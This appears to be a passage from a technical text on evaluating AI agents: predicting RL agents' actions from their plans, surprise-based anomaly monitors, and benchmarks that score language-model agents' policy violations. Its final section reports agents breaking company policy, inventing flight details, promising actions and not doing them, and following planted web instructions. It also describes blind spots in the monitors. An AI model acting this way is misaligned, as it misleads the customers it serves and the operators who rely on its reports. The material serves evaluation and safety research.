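The three-path comparison is useful only if an agent's imagined path is related to what it does next. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan with a learned world model. DRC has no world model but behaves in some ways as if it plans, such as doing better with more time to compute. IMPALA doesn't plan.

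A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the network received only the current state and action, and 87% when it also received the imagined path that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans improved accuracy by a similar amount. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved it only moderately.

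The network also predicted whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five moves. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all with this prediction. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignore the tile because it has no effect on reward. Similarly, if breaking a vase in its way doesn't lower the office robot's reward, the robot's activations may not represent the vase. Developers can avoid this by training a world model to predict the whole scene, as Chung and colleagues did.

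For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also ran the agent's policy inside a separately learned world model. With an accurate world model, these simulations predicted actions and events even better than the plans of MuZero and Thinker did. The researchers then made the world models inaccurate in three ways: by shrinking the network, by randomly cancelling 25% of the agent's actions, and by showing the player up to one step from its true position. In the example they show, the small model predicted that the player would push a box through a wall.

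Action predictions from plans generally lost less accuracy than those from simulations. Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can still choose sensible actions with a poor world model, whereas a policy run in a distorted simulation reaches states it has never encountered and behaves differently. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently more robust.

An evaluator should therefore check the actions in a plan separately from its predicted states. If the robot takes the planned actions but ends up somewhere unexpected, the world model is probably wrong. If it takes different actions, the plan may simply be out of date, since MuZero searches again at every step.

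The study covers one game, and it didn't test whether plans reveal a wrong goal. The predicting network learned from up to 50,000 of each agent's moves, so it could also misgeneralize in new conditions.

### Old world models with new goals

Changing the goal while keeping the same world model can isolate faults in the model. *AnyGoal* does this with eight new tasks built from four familiar ones. The evaluator gives the planner the goal, so a failure can't come from the agent learning the wrong goal. Each position and action in the new tasks also occurs in the training data, but many of the combinations are rare there.

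One of the original tasks is Push-T, the block-pushing task described at the start. Its training data come from an expert, who nearly always moves toward the block when far from it. A world model trained on these recordings can therefore predict the next state fairly well without using the action it receives. It would be approximating

$$p^{\pi}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\int p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\,\pi(a\mid s_t)\,da,$$

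which describes what happens when the expert $\pi$ chooses the action. This is a fault in the world model that resembles a wrong goal, because the model has absorbed the expert's preference for the block.

Avoid-T asks the agent to move around without touching the block, and Stack-T again requires contact with it. The table gives planning success, along with the rollout error over five steps as a multiple of the same model's error on Push-T:

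| World model | Push-T success | Avoid-T error | Avoid-T success | Stack-T error | Stack-T success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85% | 1.4 | 27% | 8.0 | 46% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 85% | 1.6 | 85% | 2.1 | 32% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 1.1 | 11% | 2.4 | 41% |
| Predictor given the true state | 93% | 1.2 | 100% | 476 | 71% |

The increase in rollout error predicted planning success poorly. On Avoid-T, the Sensorimotor World Model had a larger relative increase than LeWorldModel but planned as well as before, while LeWorldModel's success fell by 57 points. The figure of 476 is so large mainly because that predictor's error on Push-T was almost zero.

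To check whether the models used the actions, the researchers held the state fixed, swapped in other actions and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's behavior was most constrained, which fits the explanation above. But ignored actions can't fully explain LeWorldModel's problem on Avoid-T. The predictor with access to the true state learned from the same expert and succeeded on every trial, so the problem must lie partly in how LeWorldModel encodes images. The Sensorimotor World Model has the same basic design as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer the action connecting two states. That may explain why it handled Avoid-T, though it did worse than LeWorldModel on Stack-T.

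### Surprise as an alarm

The tests so far take place before deployment, but an evaluator can also score each observation as it arrives during use. A high log loss or prediction error, often called surprise, suggests that the actual path has diverged from the predicted one.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built an alarm from DreamerV2, a world model that compresses each camera image into a code. Surprise is the KL divergence between the code given both the history and the image, and the code predicted from the history alone. Most alarms need a threshold that someone tunes by hand. This one instead goes off when

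$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{both}\,\|\,\text{history}) > \mathrm{KL}(\text{both}\,\|\,\text{neither}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{both}\,\|\,\text{image}).$$

The right-hand side measures how much the image improves the code when the model has no history. If the model needs 10 nats to correct a prediction made from nothing and 3 nats to correct one made from the image alone, the limit is 7 nats. A familiar scene might cause 1 nat of surprise and a transformed one 8 nats.

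The alarm's false-positive rate was at most 1% in unchanged environments. Detection depended heavily on the kind of change. In the table, AUC is the chance that the alarm scores an observation from the changed environment higher than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change | Average delay (steps) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cars become invisible in the game Freeway | under 0.01 | at least 0.99 |
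| Heavy sensor noise for a simulated humanoid | under 0.01 | at least 0.99 |
| Different gravity in the game Seaquest | 46 | 0.95 |
| Weak disturbances to a cart and pole | 52 | 0.80 |
| Heavier damping of a four-legged robot's movements | 113 | 0.51 |

A rival method, RIQN, sometimes reacted sooner, but its false-positive rate averaged 31% in Atari games and 28% in the robot tasks. The rate reached 68% in the cart-and-pole task, so a short delay there is weak evidence of good detection.

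Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used a newer version of the same world model to predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with what happened. When they hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the prediction error showed a clear peak. Tripling the elbow's gear ratio in a simulated robot arm raised the error from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But the error had reached 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up a ball as normal, so a fixed threshold of 1.0 would have raised a false alarm.

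The alarm threshold should therefore depend on how much error is normal for the task. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates its alarms on 19 successful runs. If an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score in those runs, a new successful run has a 1-in-20 chance of setting off the alarm, because each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. Counting false alarms per run is stricter than counting them per step, because small risks at each step add up over a run.

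The calculation assumes that the new run resembles the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates alarms for two-armed robots in a similar way, warns that worn hardware or drifting sensors can invalidate the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calls its false-alarm level approximate even without such changes, because its threshold omits a correction for the limited number of calibration runs.

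An unfamiliar observation can be harmless. In one of the grid worlds used by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the agent had always crossed from left to right in training and never looked back at a door it had passed. When it started on the right, the alarm wrongly flagged the back of the door. Training the agent from both sides raised the alarm's accuracy in this test from 49% to 91%.

Surprise can also come from a broken sensor. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues found that surprise grew with the amount of noise. They had a simulated car ignore whichever sensors were causing the surprise, which kept its performance up when sensors failed. But the same rule could discard a working sensor that detects a real change in the world.

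The most dangerous case is a model that is confident but wrong. Suppose the office robot's world model treats a glass door as an open passage. Every camera frame matches its prediction until the robot hits the glass, so the alarm comes too late. Measuring the model's uncertainty in advance can also miss this error. The surgical-robot study includes a monitor that samples 16 predicted endpoints and measures their spread, but if all 16 samples pass through the glass, the spread is small and the monitor raises no alarm.

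Surprise also measures only the difference between the predicted path and the actual one. An agent with a perfect model of CoinRun would run past the coin without being surprised by its own progress. It might be surprised when it first sees a coin in an unusual place, which would at least warn the evaluator that the training results may no longer apply.

### Judging conduct

Comparing the actual path with the intended one doesn't require a world model. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Task Completion* for language-model agents that handle customer requests for an airline and an online shop. The standard benchmark score depends on whether the task was completed, for example whether the right booking is in the database at the end. They also checked whether the agent had obeyed company policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, done what it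 said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

| Agent | Shop: completed | Shop: completed without violations | Airline: completed | Airline: completed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved at least one violation. Mistral completed more shop tasks than Kimi, but it completed fewer without a violation. Newer models may have different rates, but the gap shows how often a task can be scored as complete despite a violation.

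GPT-5 judged all the conversations, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent. This check measures how often GPT-5 wrongly flagged a success, but not how often it missed a violation. The score also counts every violation equally, so an unanswered question disqualifies a success just as an unauthorized refund does. There is often more than one intended path, and some of the benchmark's task definitions left out legitimate ways to complete the task.

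A violation alone doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or is merely incompetent. Many of Mistral's violations were arithmetic errors in refunds or invented flight details, which look more like incompetence. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) separates the two in its definition of an aligned action for agents that operate computers. The action must serve the user's instruction, avoid unauthorized or undesired consequences, and be reasonably interpretable as a step toward the task, but it may be inefficient or fail. Looking for a refund button in the wrong menu is therefore aligned, but following an instruction planted in a web page is not, even if the agent does it skilfully.

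A world model's likelihood score also doesn't measure whether the agent behaves well. If the model gives a 99% probability to an agent's next unauthorized refund and the refund goes through, the model scores very well on that prediction even though the agent misbehaved.

To find the cause of a violation, an evaluator would need to know what the agent predicted before it acted. A language model's stated plan is an obvious place to look, but the agent may not follow it. In one recurring pattern among its airline violations, GPT-5 promised to carry out an action the customer had confirmed, then never did.
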